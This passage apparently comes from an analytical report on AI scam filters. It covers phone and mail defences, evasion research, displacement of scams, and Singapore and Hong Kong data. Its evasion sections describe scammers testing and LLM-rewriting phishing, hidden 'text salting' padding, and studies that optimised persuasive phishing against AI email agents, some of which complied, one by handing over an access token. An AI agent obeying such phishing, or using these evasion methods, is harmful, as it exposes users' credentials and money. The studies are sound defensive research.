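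These tools avoid the false-alarm problem because they don't accuse anyone of fraud. They treat all strangers alike, so couriers and clinics also have to explain why they are calling, and a text from a new plumber may go unread for a day. Their weakness is that a scammer can give a plausible reason for calling, such as "Sarah from your bank's fraud team," and an AI voice can do so thousands of times an hour. Call screening ends once the owner picks up, and iOS 26 has no equivalent of Google's analysis of what the caller then says. Other companies cannot easily fill the gap, since Apple doesn't let their apps listen to phone calls.

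Microsoft has no phone operating system, but it makes Windows and the Edge browser, which has a "scareware blocker" for a common scam on personal computers. In this scam, a web page fills the screen, plays an alarm, claims that the computer has a virus and displays the number of a fake support line. A computer-vision model on the user's machine compares full-screen pages with examples of known scams. If a page looks like one, Edge leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound and shows a warning with a small picture of the page, and the user can still choose to return to it. Microsoft released the blocker as a preview in early 2025 and turned it on by default on most computers later that year.

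The screen takeover frightens people into calling the number. Edge can end it without being certain that the page is a scam, because leaving full-screen mode does very little harm to a legitimate page. However, the feature protects only Edge users, and far more people use Chrome.

### Google's comparisons with the iPhone

Nobody appears to have published an independent field trial of any of these warnings. Google has published most of the available numbers, and it uses them to argue that Android protects people better than the iPhone.

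The largest claim is that Android protects users from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. According to a footnote in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek, 2025), this counts every call or message that Android blocked or that only triggered an alert, for suspected spam as well as scams. Across 2.8 billion devices, that is three or four per device each month. The figure measures how often the filters act, so a filter that wrongly flagged more legitimate calls and messages would score higher.

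In a survey commissioned by Google, YouGov questioned 5,100 adults in July and August 2025, 1,700 each in the United States, Brazil and India. Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week, and iPhone users were 65% more likely to report three or more. The published summary gives these ratios without the underlying percentages, so the 58% could be the difference between 10% and 16% or between 50% and 79%.

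The answers also depend on what people notice. Someone who mistakes a scam text for a real one won't report it. YouGov interviewed only people who had encountered a scam attempt on their phone. This would exclude anyone whose phone had hidden every scam from them, which may make the better filter look worse than it is.

Combining three countries could distort the result more. iPhones are much more common in the United States than in India or Brazil, and scam texts may be more common there too. Suppose, for illustration, that half the Americans in the sample had iPhones and 20% of Americans reported no scam texts, whichever phone they had. Suppose also that in the other two countries 5% had iPhones and 40% reported no scam texts, again whichever phone they had. In the combined sample, 36% of Android users and 23% of iPhone users would report no scam texts. Android users would be 54% more likely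 to report none, although the type of phone made no difference in any country. YouGov may have adjusted for this, but the summary describes only weighting to match each country's smartphone users, which would not remove the effect. Separate results for each country would show whether combining them distorted the comparison.

Google also cites two expert reviews from October 2025. The research firm Counterpoint found AI-powered protections in all ten areas it examined on Android phones but in only two on the iPhone. Google calls this study independent but lists itself as a joint source. Counting only protections that use AI puts Apple at a disadvantage, since a simple rule that silences unknown callers may stop as many scams as a classifier. Leviathan, a security firm whose review Google paid for, gave the Pixel 10 Pro 31 out of 33 and the iPhone 17 Pro 23.25.

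Both reviews compared the phones' features, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show how many scams get through. They considered only free features that are on by default. Leviathan singled out scam detection as one of Android's main advantages, but under that rule only the version for texts counts, because owners have to turn on the version for calls themselves.

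## How scammers get past classifiers

Every classifier described so far learned from past scams. Part of the third premise of the choke-point argument is that scammers cannot easily evade these classifiers by altering a scam.

Scammers can test messages before using them. Suppose a mailbox provider's filter has learned to catch the "mailbox full" email that links to a fake login page. The scammer opens a few accounts with the same provider, sends them twenty versions of the email and sees which ones reach the inbox. The scammer doesn't need to know how the filter works. The classifier gives low scores to emails that resemble past honest mail, and at least one of the many ways to ask for a password probably resembles it closely enough. The scammer needs only one such version and can use it until the provider notices.

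Testing emails on a new account has drawbacks for scammers. They learn whether each email passed the classifier but not how narrowly, and the provider gets a sample of the scam. The result may also differ for the victim's account, because the new account lacks the victim's contact history.

A filter can be much less accurate against someone who keeps changing an email until it passes than on a fixed collection of emails. Gmail's 99.9% figure probably lies somewhere in between, because it covers real mail, some of it from scammers who adapt but most of it probably from bulk senders who make little effort to evade the filter.

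### Fixed collections and altered emails

Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, trained two classifiers on emails from six public collections. One weighs which words an email contains, and the other, DistilBERT, is a small language model that also uses context. The classifiers were right 98.6% and 99.0% of the time on emails held back from the same collections, but both were right only about 64% of the time on 275 emails that other researchers' programs had altered by swapping words and characters.

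Most of the errors were false positives. The 275 emails included 112 honest ones, and the two classifiers flagged 78 and 85 of them as phishing. Scammers have no reason to disguise honest mail, so those errors are weak evidence of evasion. The more relevant measure is the share of phishing each classifier missed, which rose from 1.3% to 12.9% for the word-based classifier and from 1.2% to 9.2% for DistilBERT.

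Part of that rise may be due to the emails' unfamiliar source rather than the alterations. But the altered emails dated from 2023, so nobody had tuned them to these two classifiers. A scammer able to test emails against the classifiers could presumably do better.

### Rewriting phishing with a language model

*Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring evasion of real products. It tested three deployed filters: Gmail's, one from the security company Proofpoint, and SpamAssassin, which is free and open-source. The researchers had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the subject and body of 600 phishing emails from an old public collection to sound more like routine business mail. In a second version, GPT-4o also had three sample rewrites to imitate. For Gmail, the researchers sent the emails to test accounts and recorded which folder each one reached.

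| Filter | Originals missed, out of 600 | Missed after rewriting | Missed after rewriting from samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 (1.8%) | 41 (6.8%) | 117 (19.5%) |
| Proofpoint | 8 (1.3%) | 46 (7.7%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| SpamAssassin | 24 (4.0%) | 55 (9.2%) | 135 (22.5%) |

Of 400 advance-fee scam emails, Gmail missed 4 in their original form and 49 once rewritten. The sample rewrites raised that number only to 51.

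The columns can be usefully compared because the underlying scams stayed the same and only the text changed. But the percentages are a poor guide to how much AI-written phishing reaches Gmail users. Gmail also sent 27 of the 600 honest emails to spam. Users would not tolerate losing 4.5% of their ordinary mail, so the test conditions must have differed a good deal from normal use. Google also added a large language model to Gmail's defences in late 2024, after the test.

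Afane and colleagues also retrained three simple classifiers on AI-rewritten phishing, and accuracy on rewritten emails rose by 10 to 13 percentage points. A provider that obtains samples of a new style can recover much of the accuracy it lost, at least until the style changes again.

In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation of why rewriting works. They found that phishing written by language models shares more vocabulary with honest email than older phishing does. They call this semantic similarity, but their method measures overlap in words, giving rare words more weight, so two emails that make the same request in different words would score low. The shared vocabulary weakens a classifier that relies on word choice, but the email still has to ask for a click, a password or a payment.

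More recent laboratory tests show that the effect depends heavily on the combination of classifier and rewriting. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten publicly available phishing detectors on human-written and AI-written emails in *SoK*, a review they have since updated. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written emails, and the best one fell from 0.78 to 0.53. But the human and AI emails came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

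Two of their comparisons avoid that problem. In the first, they ran the same 1,600 phishing messages through different rewriting methods. The best detector scored 0.74 when a program mainly substituted synonyms but 0.46 when a language model rewrote the messages freely. In the second, they gave different models the same instructions for writing phishing emails. The same detector caught 7.4% of the emails written by DeepSeek, while another caught 87.8%. One classifier may catch messages that another misses, which favours a provider that runs several.

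Stronger models are also better at classifying reworded emails. In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) used AI to write six variants of each of 3,300 emails, then had two language models classify the originals and variants. The older Qwen 2.5 did worse on the variants than on the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well on the variants as on the originals, or up to two percentage points better.

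Gemini mistook 33 phishing emails for legitimate ones when it saw only the subject and body, and 13 when it also saw the sender, links and attachment names. The extra information also cut the number of legitimate emails it mistook for phishing from 398 to 215. Some of this benefit comes from how Toth and colleagues built the test. They allowed only lookalike or invented domains in the phishing variants, while legitimate ones could use real companies' domains. They also aimed for variety and did not tune any of the emails to get past a model.

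*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) claims robust detection from a system that corrects spelling and separates run-together words before classifying an email, which undoes some common disguises. The paper reports 94.26% accuracy on about 27,000 emails from later years than the training data. It also reports an F1 score of 84.39%, a measure that combines the share of phishing caught with the share of alarms that were right. If both figures describe the same model, it missed about 7% of the phishing and flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate mail, a false-alarm rate far too high for any inbox.

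The legitimate emails in this test all came from one company, Enron, and none was later than 2002, whereas the phishing emails dated from 2015 onwards, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise Enron. The AI-written sample had only 88 emails, 43 from ChatGPT and 45 from Llama, which the researchers kept from about 300. Even if the system had caught all 88, its true miss rate could be around 3%. Spelling correction, like RETVec, does little against AI-written emails.

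### A million emails with hidden text

Laboratory rewriting may not resemble what scammers actually do. In the clearest recent case from the field, scammers appear at first sight to have had a large success. The OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting*, an AI-written summary in its public record of AI incidents, states that the defences "fail to detect the threats effectively".

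In July 2026, the security company Barracuda published *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters*. Its researchers had detected more than a million phishing emails since April that offered gift cards, loyalty points or expiring rewards in the name of retailers. Each email also contained a long harmless passage, such as a story about training a puppy, that software would read but the recipient would not see. Spammers have padded emails this way for years, a practice called text salting.

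Scammers can mislead a filter that measures the share of suspicious words in an email by padding the message with harmless text the recipient can't see. Five suspicious words make up a quarter of a 20-word message, but about 1% once 400 harmless words are added. This hidden padding can also mislead a language model that receives an email's source code with no indication of which parts are visible. Barracuda thinks AI has made the technique more common, because a model can write new padding for every email at almost no cost, so filters have no repeated passage to recognise.

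The million emails are only those that Barracuda detected, perhaps some of them after delivery. Barracuda did not say how many others reached inboxes or how well other companies' filters performed. The campaign is therefore good evidence that scammers are trying to mislead AI filters, but weak evidence that they succeed. It was also small compared with the roughly 7.6 billion phishing emails that Microsoft alone detected between April and June.

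Hidden text can also help defenders detect a scam, because a filter can compare what the recipient will see with the email's source code. Some legitimate newsletters hide a line of preview text, but few hide a whole story. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* quotes Barracuda analyst Pranati Sethy as saying, "Email defenses need to identify what is hidden." A scammer who stops hiding the padding has to put it where the reader can see it, which makes a gift-card offer look odd.

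### When the reader is an AI agent

Some people now let a language model read their mail, draft replies and act on requests, so a scammer may be able to defraud them by deceiving only the model.

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, had 11 models decide on their own whether to proceed with the link in an email or block it. A language model wrote the 2,000 test emails, half of which were phishing emails with real malicious links. Litvak tried ten versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. GPT-4o-mini let through less than 1% of the phishing emails when the instructions put security first and 97% when they put efficiency first.

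The security-first instructions were not a solution, as the averages across all 11 models show.

| Standing instructions | Phishing let through | Honest mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Bare task, no further guidance | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

Litvak then gave the models more specific instructions, telling them to check whether the sender's domain matched the domain in the link. With these instructions, GPT-4o-mini caught 93.7% of the phishing emails and blocked only 3.8% of the legitimate emails. However, it caught only 30% of the 73 phishing emails whose sender and link shared a domain, which a scammer can arrange by registering one domain for about $10 a year. Across all the models, the detection rate with these instructions was 43% for those emails and 85% for the other phishing emails.

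The models were following Litvak's instructions. When they explained at any length why they had approved one of these emails, 98% of the explanations cited the matching domains. One model's output mentioned an odd path in a link, but the model approved the email anyway because the domains matched.

The 3.8% also makes the classifier look better than it would on ordinary mail, because the domains matched in 98.4% of the honest test emails. Ordinary mail often links to other domains, for instance to a shared document or a video call. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 honest emails of this kind.

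Litvak also tested a version in which the models could overrule a match if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o-mini's detection of the matching-domain emails rose to 77%, and it blocked 8% of honest mail. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught nearly all of them but blocked 52% of honest mail. Litvak concludes that the models mainly lacked information. They could not look up a domain's registration date or open the link in a safe environment, and some invented plausible histories for domains they did not know. A mailbox provider has that information, so an agent working behind a good filter should do better than these models.

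Tan, Li and Zhao (2026), in *AgentPhishing*, tested newer models and adapted the emails to them. They began with phishing from old public collections, and all six agents caught every email. Next, a program generated phishing emails, showed them to one agent, and revised its method of writing them whenever the revision raised this score:

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

Here D is the share of phishing emails the agent detected, C is the share in which it complied with the scammer's request, and F₁ is the F1 score. An agent that catches all phishing without a false alarm scores 0, and one that misses and obeys every phishing email scores 1. The emails had to look realistic and could not contain commands aimed at the software, so they worked by persuasion, as they would on a person.

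Qwen3.7-Plus's score rose from 0.12 on phishing from the program's starting method to 0.95 after the revisions. Kimi K2.5 also did very badly. In one example, a supposed colleague chatted about a shared project, then asked for an access token, and Kimi complied. Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 often failed to detect the phishing but complied less. The scores of Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed little. In a test of nine other agents, four detected fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and complied with more than 45%.

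This is the clearest available measurement of the difference between fixed and adaptive accuracy, since the same agents had perfect records against fixed attacks but widely differing ones against adaptive attacks. It probably overstates the danger in actual use. The agents saw only the sender, subject, text and links of each email, and no filter screened the emails first. Tan and colleagues counted phishing as detected only if the agent reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from the email, so a harmless reply counted as a miss. They also recorded the actions the agents chose without carrying them out. A company that supplies both the mailbox and the agent can require the owner's approval before the agent sends a password or a payment, however persuasive the email is.

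### What a scammer cannot rewrite

Scammers can use AI to vary the wording of every email, but they still have to get a domain, a web page, an account to send from and a bank account to receive the money from elsewhere. They tend to reuse these.

Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) contains good evidence that evasion methods matter. In March 2026 Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that other criminals used to run phishing campaigns. Microsoft linked an average of 15.1 million phishing emails a month to the service in the second half of 2025, and 1.2 million in June 2026, a fall of 92%. By then Tycoon2FA had lost Cloudflare's protection, which had made its pages harder to scan, and no other service had grown to a comparable size.

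Many of Tycoon2FA's pages sat behind a CAPTCHA, a test that keeps out automated visitors, including the programs that providers use to inspect links. Phishing that used CAPTCHAs fell from nearly 12 million attacks in March to 2.2 million in June. Such a large drop after the loss of one supplier suggests that scammers need more than better wording. Still, Tycoon2FA's 15.1 million emails a month were well under 1% of the phishing that Microsoft detects, so its loss made little difference to the total.

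Scammers can also easily change other parts of an email. In April, 79% of phishing emails that used QR codes had the code in a PDF. By June that share had fallen to 58%, and Word files had risen to 40%. Microsoft has seen this swap several times in the past year. It requires no AI, and a filter trained to flag one type of file has to be retrained.

Domains cost money, but not enough to stop a targeted scam. Heiding and colleagues estimated the expected return from one AI-written phishing email at about $1.73, given a 54% click rate. If a careful scammer sends only ten emails from a $10 domain, the domain adds $1 to the cost of each email and still leaves a profit. At the 12% click rate of their ordinary spam, one email earns about 38 cents, so the scammer has to send at least 27 from each domain to pay for it, which makes the domain easier to spot. Judging domains therefore hurts crude bulk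 scams much more than personalised ones, which AI has made cheap.

Some scams give a filter even less to examine. On 1 June 2026 Microsoft observed a campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Some emails appeared to come from a sales executive and asked for a list of customers' unpaid invoices. Others appeared to come from the company's chief executive or president and asked payroll to send that person's salary to a new account. A script sent them through Amazon's email service from a Slovak domain with working authentication, so they passed the sender checks. They contained no malicious link or attachment and asked only for a reply.

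Even this campaign reused a domain and an Amazon account that a provider could track, and sending so many emails in three hours created an obvious pattern. A scammer who emailed only twenty payroll clerks would leave almost no pattern. Microsoft did not say how many of the campaign's emails its filters stopped.

In the same quarter, between 87% and 92% of first emails in business email compromise were general openers such as "Are you at your desk?", and only 3 to 8% asked outright for a specific transaction or document. No classifier can reliably distinguish that question from the same one sent by a real manager, and rewriting it with AI would not help the scammer. Scammers ask for money after the employee replies, when the filter may treat them as a known contact. By then, the bank that holds the receiving account may be better placed than the email provider to stop the scam.

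## When scammers switch to another route

A scammer who cannot get a message past one company's classifier can send it through another company's service. Criminologists call this displacement, which means a defence moves crime elsewhere instead of preventing it. Offenders may switch to another place, time, target, method or type of crime.

The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which targets that the defence doesn't cover also become safer. Offenders may not know how far the defence extends, or may decide that the crime is no longer worth the effort. If Apple closed enough accounts to make parcel scams unprofitable in Singapore, for example, a gang might stop texting Android owners there too.

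### How often crime moves

*Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bower, 2017) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder to commit. Of the checks for displacement, 26% found some, and about as many checks found that the benefits had spread beyond the measure's target. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of size, the crime that moved to nearby places was on average less than the crime prevented, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reached a similar conclusion about policing that concentrates on small areas.

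Most of this research concerns street crime. The example closest to scams in the Center's guide is cheque fraud in Sweden. New identity checks greatly reduced it, with no sign that offenders switched to other crimes. But the guide warns that researchers may miss displacement into crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, whether offenders switch to another route depends on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives and how close those alternatives are. All three factors make a parcel scammer likely to move from SMS to iMessage. The scammer does this for a living, can reuse the same message and fake courier page, and reaches the same phone. Moving from parcel texts to business email compromise is much harder, because the scammer has to learn how a company pays its suppliers and often break into a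 mailbox. So scams should move more easily between similar routes than between very different ones.

### Computing a displacement rate

Suppose a country starts blocking scam texts. The numbers here are invented.

| Scam cases per month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SMS, the defended route | 100 | 40 |
| iMessage, the neighbouring route | 20 | 50 |
| Fake online shops, for comparison | 200 | 200 |

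SMS scams fell by 60 a month and iMessage scams rose by 30, so the displacement rate is 30/60, or 50%. The country still has 30 fewer scams a month.

Real crime figures also rise and fall for unrelated reasons, so British crime scientists devised a measure that uses a comparison area to allow for the general trend. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives this weighted displacement quotient as

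WDQ = (Dₐ/Cₐ − D_b/C_b) / (Rₐ/Cₐ − R_b/C_b)

R is the number of crimes in the defended area, D the number in the neighbouring area and C the number in the comparison area, with b for before and a for after. In the example, the quotient is (0.25 − 0.10) / (0.20 − 0.50), or −0.5. A negative value indicates displacement and a positive one diffusion. Below −1, displacement exceeds the gain. The quotient makes sense only if crime fell in the defended area, because otherwise the defence had nothing to displace. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* treats this condition as essential.

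The comparison route must also be free of displaced crime, which is hard to guarantee for scams. Suppose the fake shops rose from 200 to 250 because some SMS scammers had switched to running them. That rise would enter the formula as the general trend. The quotient would improve to −0.29, and the companion formula for the total effect would show the defence preventing 60 scams a month, even though the total over all three routes had risen from 320 to 340.

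Counting cases can also miss a rise in losses. If half the blocked scams move to another route and each then takes more than twice as much money as before, victims lose more in total than they would have without the defence.

### Singapore moves the protection, and the scammers move too

Singapore has one of the better-documented cases. Text messages can show a sender's name instead of a number, and scammers used to enter the name of a bank or agency. In March 2022 Singapore set up a registry where organisations could reserve their sender names. According to IMDA, the telecoms regulator, SMS scams fell 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. That starting quarter may have been unusually bad, because the SMS share of all scam reports fell much less, from 10% in 2021 to about 8%.

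Registration became compulsory on 31 January 2023, and texts from unregistered sender names are now labelled "Likely-SCAM". IMDA reports that the number of registered merchants grew from 198 in October 2022 to nearly 4,000 by the end of 2023.

Over the same period, reported scams of all kinds rose from 13,576 in the first half of 2022 to 22,853 in the first half of 2023. Scammers switching away from SMS can explain little of this increase. If SMS accounted for about 8% of cases in early 2022, that was roughly 1,100 cases, and the total grew by more than 9,000. Scams were growing on routes that the registry had never covered.

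Since July 2024, Singapore's government agencies have sent their texts under a single protected name, "gov.sg". The Singapore Police Force reports that agencies have sent 360 million messages this way and that scammers have sent none under that name. This protection covers only one name and only text messages.

But the registry works only on SMS. Apple's iMessage and the newer chat system in Google Messages send messages over the internet but display them alongside ordinary texts. Someone used to trusting "gov.sg" on a text might well trust it on an iMessage. By November 2025 the police had seen scammers impersonate other registered senders on these services, including over 120 cases involving SingPost, the postal company, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025).

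On 24 November 2025 the police ordered Apple and Google to make two changes within six days. The companies had to stop accounts and group chats from displaying names that imitate "gov.sg" or a government agency, or filter out messages from those that did. They also had to hide unknown senders' profile names or show them less prominently than the phone number. Both companies said they would comply. The maximum fine for disobeying was S$1 million, which Parliament has since raised to S$10 million, as Sun (2026) reports in *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*.

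The next large wave began on 24 June 2026, when parcel scams surged on iMessage. The messages again came from foreign numbers and random email addresses. The scammers put the courier's name in the text and in a link that resembled the courier's own address, so they did not need a false profile name. By 5 August the police had received 251 reports, with losses above S$1.2 million, or about S$4,800 per case, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies Via Apple Imessage* (2026). Two weeks later the police put the losses at about S$2.2 million and said they had disrupted more than 30,000 iMessage accounts since June, according to AsiaOne's *Apple iMessage courier phishing scams* (2026).

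The order may have pushed scammers towards random addresses, or scammers may have used these addresses because they cost almost nothing. Either way, the order did not cover this scam, since its first requirement protects only government names and its second only demotes a profile name that these scammers did not need. The 30,000 accounts show that closing accounts one at a time is slow against someone who can open them in bulk.

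### Asking the victim to remove the protection

Apple already had a defence against this scam. In Messages, a link from an unknown sender does not open until the recipient replies. The scammers asked people to reply "Y" or "1" to acknowledge the message, and the police think the purpose was to make the link work. Victims who replied switched off the protection, probably without knowing it existed.

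Other scammers avoided links. In September, they sent iMessages posing as the bank DBS or the shopping site Shopee, which warned of a suspicious transaction and gave a hotline to call, according to AsiaOne's *Apple iMessage phishing scams* (2026). The person who answered asked for card details and one-time passcodes. Apple's screening of unknown callers doesn't help here because the victim makes the call.

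In early November, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Resurgence Of Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies* (2026) warned of a new round of courier scams. Quek's *Beware of phishing scams impersonating courier companies via Apple iMessage* (2026) reports that the messages used the names of smaller couriers and came from different countries' numbers, and that some still asked recipients to reply "Y". Scammers also posed as public clinics and claimed that recipients had unpaid bills.

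By then, iPhones in Singapore screened unknown senders by default. Links from strangers now stay disabled until the recipient adds the sender to their contacts or marks them as known, according to AsiaOne's *Police warn of iMessage delivery phishing scams after victims lose over $31k* (2026). Courier scams on iMessage cost victims S$31,000 between 31 October and 14 November, while the police estimate of losses had risen by S$1 million in a fortnight in August.

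That difference is encouraging, and only the maker of the operating system can set a new default on every iPhone. It is still weak evidence that the default caused the fall. The November figure covers the start of a wave, some victims will not yet have noticed the theft, and the police had spent months closing accounts and warning the public. Scammers could also get around the new rule by asking victims to save the number "so the driver can reach you". On an Android phone, saving the number would also exempt the scammer from Google's call analysis and its limits on risky steps during calls with strangers.

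Scammers can also move people off a defended route. The Singapore Police Force describes emails in which a scammer posing as the chief executive asks an employee for their personal mobile number, then asks them on WhatsApp to buy gift cards, supposedly for staff or clients. Only the first request, which looks harmless, passes through the employer's mail filter. The employee buys the cards in person, often at a 7-Eleven, and sends the codes to the scammer.

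Scammers also switch routes at the payment stage. Since October 2025 Singapore's main banks have blocked or held transfers that would drain a large account, and they also impose waiting periods after a customer raises a transfer limit. The police report that victims deposit cash at machines, or give a courier gold or their bank card and PIN. They now work with gold dealers so that shop staff can recognise a victim buying bullion for a scammer.

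### What the half-year totals can show

In the first half of 2026, Singapore's scam cases fell 14.4% from a year earlier and losses fell 17.9%, to S$410.6 million. The iMessage wave began six days before the period ended, so these totals include almost none of it. At the rate of its first eight weeks, the wave would cause about S$7 million in losses over half a year, compared with S$9.6 million lost to all phishing in the first half of 2026.

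The Singapore Police Force also counts cases by how the scammer made contact.

| First contact | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49.1% |
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −23.7% |
| Messaging platforms | 4,731 | 4,636 | −2.0% |
| Online shopping platforms | 1,857 | 1,890 | +1.8% |
| All other methods | 3,967 | 4,176 | +5.3% |

Cases through calls and social media fell by nearly 3,000 while the routes that grew gained 242, so displacement was at most partial. Some callers may have moved to messaging, where cases might otherwise have fallen further. Messaging cases fell only 2.0% overall, even though WhatsApp cases fell 6.6%, WeChat cases 33.0% and Telegram cases 2.1%, so cases on the remaining messaging services, which seem to include iMessage, must have risen.

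The police say scammers are shifting from mobile lines to online platforms. Their evidence is that they disrupted 19% fewer mobile lines than a year earlier but 13% more WhatsApp lines, 46% more online accounts and advertisements, and 72% more websites. Those counts also depend on where the police look, and the police attribute part of the rise to their own improved capabilities.

Two types of scam give a clearer hint of displacement. Cases in which a caller poses as a friend fell from 1,052 to 353, while social media impersonation cases rose from 397 to 587. In two-thirds of the social media cases, the scammer wrote to the contacts of a hacked WhatsApp account, often asking for an emergency loan. This is much the same trick as the fake-friend call, but done by message. If the whole rise were displacement, the rate would be 190/699, or about 27%, well below the level that would cancel the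 gain. Losses are less informative, because one theft of S$2.1 million accounts for more than the entire rise in social media impersonation losses.

Total scam losses fell 17.9%, but business email compromise cases rose 67.9% and losses from them rose 193.1%, to S$57.3 million. Without business email compromise, total losses would have fallen by about 26%. Attributing its rise to displacement from the iMessage order or the SMS registry would be wrong, because it requires quite different skills and targets companies.

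Nobody can credit the overall fall in cases to any one measure. Between September 2025 and February 2026, Singapore introduced caning for scammers, limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards, restricted the accounts of people who had lent theirs to scammers, and ordered Meta, Apple and Google to act against impersonation. More than 1.3 million phone subscribers have chosen to block calls from overseas, which may explain much of the fall in phone scams. Cases had also fallen 26.0% in the first half of 2025, before the order to Apple and Google. The police publish no separate count of fake government messages on iMessage and Google Messages, which is the figure needed to test that order's effect.

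Even the size of the fall is uncertain. The police first put losses in the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million, then raised the figure to S$500.2 million after reclassifying cases (Chua, 2026, *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026*). If they raise the 2026 figure by a similar proportion, the fall will be nearer 10%.

### Hong Kong's before and after

Hong Kong launched a similar defence for SMS on 28 December 2023. Only registered senders may use a name that begins with "#" (Hong Kong Legislative Council paper, 2025). The scheme at first covered mainly phone companies, banks and some government departments, then opened to all sectors in February 2024, according to *SMS Sender Registration Scheme open to all sectors*, a notice from OFCA, the city's communications regulator.

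Police then recorded a rise in phone scams from 3,213 in 2023 to 9,204 in 2024. The 2023 total comes from half-yearly figures in Hong Kong Free Press' *Spam or scam* (2024), and the 2024 total from later figures in the Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong*. Calls from fake customer-service staff, a tactic that first appeared in 2024, made up 5,575 of that year's cases, which is 93% of the increase if the two sources count the same thing.

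The timing fits a shift from texts to calls, but it would also fit a new script that happened to work. Showing displacement would require evidence that scam texts fell in 2024, and Hong Kong's phishing total does not separate texts from other routes. The public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), reported suspected scam messages that carried the "#" prefix, so scammers had not abandoned texts altogether.

In 2025 there was no sign that scammers had switched routes. Phishing cases fell 60%, from 2,731 to 1,093, while phone scams fell 6.3% and scams involving paid dates fell 44.7%. Yet phishing losses rose 112.9% to HK$110 million, according to the South China Morning Post, because the average loss rose from about HK$19,000 to about HK$100,000. Police say that scammers used to collect card numbers but now try to take over whole accounts, including bank, share-trading and WhatsApp accounts.

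Hong Kong's officials have treated a drop in the suspicious overseas calls that phone companies intercept as a sign that their measures work. It may be, but interceptions would also drop if scammers had moved to calls that the filters miss.

### Once the victim is convinced

In Singapore, victims made the transfer themselves in 80.8% of scams in the first half of 2026, up from 78.8% a year earlier. The number of these cases still fell by 12%, to about 13,600. The remaining cases, in which the scammer generally took the money directly, fell by about 22%, to about 3,200. Cases fell faster where a technical defence can break the scam, for instance by stopping a stolen password from working.

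Filters do little for the larger group because warnings lose their effect as the victim comes to trust the scammer. When the first message arrives, the recipient has no reason to trust the sender, and a warning or a missing link may be enough to end the contact. A few weeks later, the victim trusts the sender more than the warning. The scammer may have said in advance that the bank will ask awkward questions, or that the investigation is secret. The victim then helps the scammer by moving to another app, saving the number or withdrawing cash when the bank holds a transfer. A better classifier does little at this point because the victim has decided to ignore warnings.

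Since July 2025, Singapore law has allowed police, in the most extreme cases, to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who still believe the scammer after officers have spoken to them. Police issued 18 such orders in the first year.

Many other victims can still be reached late in a scam. In the first half of 2026 the police and partner banks sent text alerts to more than 9,180 people who were being scammed, and they estimate that this averted S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 each. The estimate depends on how much the victims might otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe. Sending the alerts also required identifying the victims first. When a scam has moved to WhatsApp and then to a bank transfer, the bank is more likely to know who the victim is than the company that filtered the first message.

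## Honest senders, private messages and the power to block

A company that can block a scammer's messages can also block anyone else's. The fourth premise of the choke-point argument is that honest people lose little from this power. Part of the loss is easy to overlook because it falls on people who didn't choose the provider. Gmail's users chose Gmail and get a cleaner inbox in return. When its filter hides a clinic's appointment letter or a plumber's quote, the sender loses too, but has no contract with Google and often doesn't know the message was hidden.

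### A bad morning at Gmail, and a choir

On 24 January 2026, a part of Gmail that analyses incoming mail had a brief error. Other parts kept resending their requests until they overloaded the spam checks. For almost five hours, Gmail delivered some mail without fully checking it, with a banner warning that the message had not been scanned for spam, unverified senders or harmful software. Google (2026) reports that some emails arrived up to ten minutes late but none was lost.

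The fault did honest senders little harm, because Google let their mail through with a warning instead of holding it, but it gave scammers an unusual opening. Gmail usually blocks about 3 billion unwanted emails in that much time, and Google did not say how many messages went unchecked. Gmail's scale helps it recognise scams, but it also means that its errors affect far more people than a small mail host's would.

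People who run small mail servers have a more lasting problem, because filters that rely on a sender's record have little data about them. Carlos Fenollosa, an engineer, gave up his personal mail server in 2022 after running it for 23 years. He complained that the large providers sent mail from such servers to spam or discarded it, sometimes because they distrusted a whole block of internet addresses.

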